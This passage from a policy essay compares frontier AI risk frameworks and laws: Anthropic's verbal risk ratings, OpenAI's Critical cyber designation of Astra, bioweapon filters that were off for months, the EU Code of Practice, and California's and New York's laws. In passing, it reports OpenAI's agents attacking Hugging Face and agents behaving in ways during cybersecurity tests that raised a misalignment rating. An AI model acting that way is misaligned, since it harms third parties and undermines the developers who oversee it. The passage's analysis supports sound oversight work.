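It is less true of what happens after a system reaches a threshold. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the one from August 2026 contains something like a risk equation for misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against their developers' intentions. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic divides the risk into several kinds of misalignment and breaks each down as follows:

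Risk = probability of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

This is the structure that the method calls for, but Anthropic's published ratings are verbal, such as "very unlikely" and "low", even though it describes its risk reports as quantifying risk. Verbal ratings are hard to multiply into an overall risk estimate. One reader could take the probability to be 1 in 10,000 and the share of unprevented harm to be 1%, while another takes them to be 1 in 100 and 30%. Both could accept the same verbal argument, although the second reader's risk estimate is 3,000 times the first's.

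Developers have therefore considered likelihood mostly at the last step, when they judge the residual risk of a particular system. This is the reverse of the indirect use that Koessler and colleagues recommend for now. Judging one finished system with known safeguards is probably easier, but by then the company has paid for the system and wants to use it.

### OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September,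 OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level, as *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, and it began a limited release two days later.

OpenAI followed the more cautious rule by starting to act before it was sure that Astra had reached the threshold. The drawback is that "cannot rule out" has no probability attached, so a developer that acts on a 1% chance and one that waits for a 30% chance can both use the phrase. As tests become less informative, developers will be able to rule out less, and the phrase could eventually apply to every new system.

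In its August announcement, OpenAI gave reasons based on Astra's capabilities, but no estimate of how many attackers would use Astra or how much damage they would do. The announcement would not need such an estimate if OpenAI had derived its threshold from a risk limit, but it hasn't, so nobody can tell how much risk a system just below Critical would add.

OpenAI's safeguards also came late because in 2025 it had not specified how it would respond to the Critical level. It was still strengthening monitoring and containment while the first system at that level was in training. OpenAI attributed the urgency of this work to Astra and to its own agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. A developer using the method would have worked out in advance how strong the safeguards had to be.

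Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities. Restricting access is the right kind of response because it reduces the number of attackers who can use the system. Anterola and colleagues calculated a target for Claude Mythos Preview, but outsiders have no such target to compare OpenAI's restriction with.

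Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to revise its framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

### Anthropic's decisions on chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has applied a "cannot rule out" standard since May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons, so it turned on stronger protections as a precaution, including measures to keep the model from helping with certain dangerous tasks.

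A year later the evidence was stronger. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documents, the company judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons, yet called the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". The two judgments are compatible because the risk rating, unlike the threshold, takes safeguards into account, so its accuracy depends on how well they work.

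In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of these safeguards had not been running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the lapse lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. As a result, Anthropic revised the verdict in its February risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the new report, notes that the rating rose but stayed within "low".

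Contractors are presumably less likely than anonymous users to want a biological weapon, so the added risk may have been small. But the case shows how good test results for a safeguard can mislead. Suppose a filter stops 90% of the dangerous attempts it checks, but checks only nine in ten. It then stops 81% overall. If the risk limit required 87%, the developer would exceed the limit even though its tests showed 90%. A developer needs to measure how much of its traffic a filter covers as well as how well the filter works.

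In 2025 Anthropic defined its more advanced biological threshold as a substantial improvement in what moderately resourced state programmes could develop. On 26 May 2026 it revised its threshold for new weapons to refer to replacing scarce specialists. Two weeks later, in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the revised threshold.

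Under the 2025 wording, that finding would have crossed the threshold or come close to it. Anthropic's reason for the May change was that the new wording better tracks the threat it is worried about. That may be true, since a team that still lacks the crucial specialist may get nowhere. thezvi considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A team could use AI to make many ordinary researchers faster without replacing any specialist. A risk model that included several routes to the same weapon would show how much the narrower wording leaves out.

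Anthropic now acts as though its models have crossed a threshold for significantly helping attackers with chemical or biological weapons, according to a Benzinga story on Webull.

Developers judge some new models by comparing them with a stronger model they have already assessed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded overall that the model didn't advance beyond the company's most capable model. This kind of comparison saves a lot of work and is sound if the stronger model's assessment is right, but any error in that assessment carries over to every weaker model that relies on it.

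### Anthropic's judgments about automated research and misalignment

Anthropic's tests of automated research are now barely informative. The post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* finds that the company kept its rating at "low", but with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests were saturated. On a separate measure of how far a system could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, an internal model called Model 2 reached 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

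Developers can fall back on surveying their staff, which brings the usual problems of expert judgment. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part on automated research in Anthropic's February report. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answers. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. One miscounted answer can matter in a small survey, and METR could catch the error only because Anthropic had disclosed enough of its evidence.

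Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because of AI agents' recent behaviour during cybersecurity tests. Webull reports that Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the higher rating because it was less certain. This is like using the upper end of a numerical range, but with verbal ratings. But without numbers, nobody can say how much more uncertainty would have moved the rating to "moderate", or what the company would then have to do.

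### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The July 2025 Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act's duties still apply to Meta.

On paper, the Code covers more of the method than any company framework does. For each systemic risk, signatories must develop risk scenarios, model the pathways to harm, and estimate its probability and severity. They may give the estimate as a range of percentages and damages in euros, but they may also use a verbal score such as "moderate". Jackson and colleagues note that the Code does not specify which modelling methods to use.

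The developer must then set measurable risk tiers defined by the model's capabilities. The definitions may also include risk estimates or the model's tendency to behave in certain ways. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so the developer always has a next threshold to watch for. If tiers don't suit a risk, the developer may define other acceptance criteria.

The developer must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in its assessments and for safeguards that may fail. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

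The Code requires developers to justify their acceptance criteria but sets no limit on the risk they can accept, so two signatories could accept very different risks and both produce clearly defined tiers. The European Commission, which could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026, can question a weak justification. It would be in a stronger position if it had published a limit, or at least a format that made developers' estimates comparable.

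### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds a developer uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how the developer assesses whether a model has reached them, and how it decides on safeguards. It must also cover risks from the developer's own use of its models. Developers must publish a summary of their assessment when they release a new model.

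The law lets developers decide where to set these thresholds. Its severity figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries is far lower than the one in OpenAI's framework, so a capability that could cause a disaster killing 200 people would matter under the law but might never reach OpenAI's High level. Anthropic handles the mismatch by using "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its scaling policy and addressing the legal definition in a separate compliance document.

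A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A company can still raise a threshold just before a system reaches it, but the change becomes public. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. The law may therefore discourage the numerical limits that would make thresholds easier to check.

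New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which is a vague limit on risk. The final law instead requires developers to publish and follow a framework, as California's does. It also adds a state office to oversee developers and requires them to report serious incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's.

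GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. The laws took over capability thresholds that companies had written without a risk limit, which helps explain why the laws have the same gap.

### The method and current practice compared

| | Risk limit | Risk model | Likelihood of harm | Capability thresholds | Matching safeguards |
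|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Severity only | Describes pathways | Harm must be plausible | Two per area | Set for High, left open for Critical |
| Anthropic, July 2026 policy | Omitted | Describes pathways in risk reports | Verbal ratings of residual risk | Four, revised often | Own plans, plus stricter recommendations that bind only in some situations |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Omitted | Describes foreseeable paths | Mentions expected harm without an amount | One or more per area | Security levels and safety cases |
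| Meta, 2025 framework | Outcomes without a likelihood | Describes threat scenarios | Harm must be plausible | Capabilities that enable a scenario | No release, or an end to development |
| EU Code of Practice | Left to the developer | Required, method left open | Required, but may be verbal | Required, level left to the developer | Required before going ahead |
| California's SB 53 | Severity set, likelihood left vague | Left open | Left open | Required, level left to the developer | Developer must describe and apply its own |
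| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No numerical likelihood | Left open | Left open | Left to the developer's framework | Developer must describe and apply its own |
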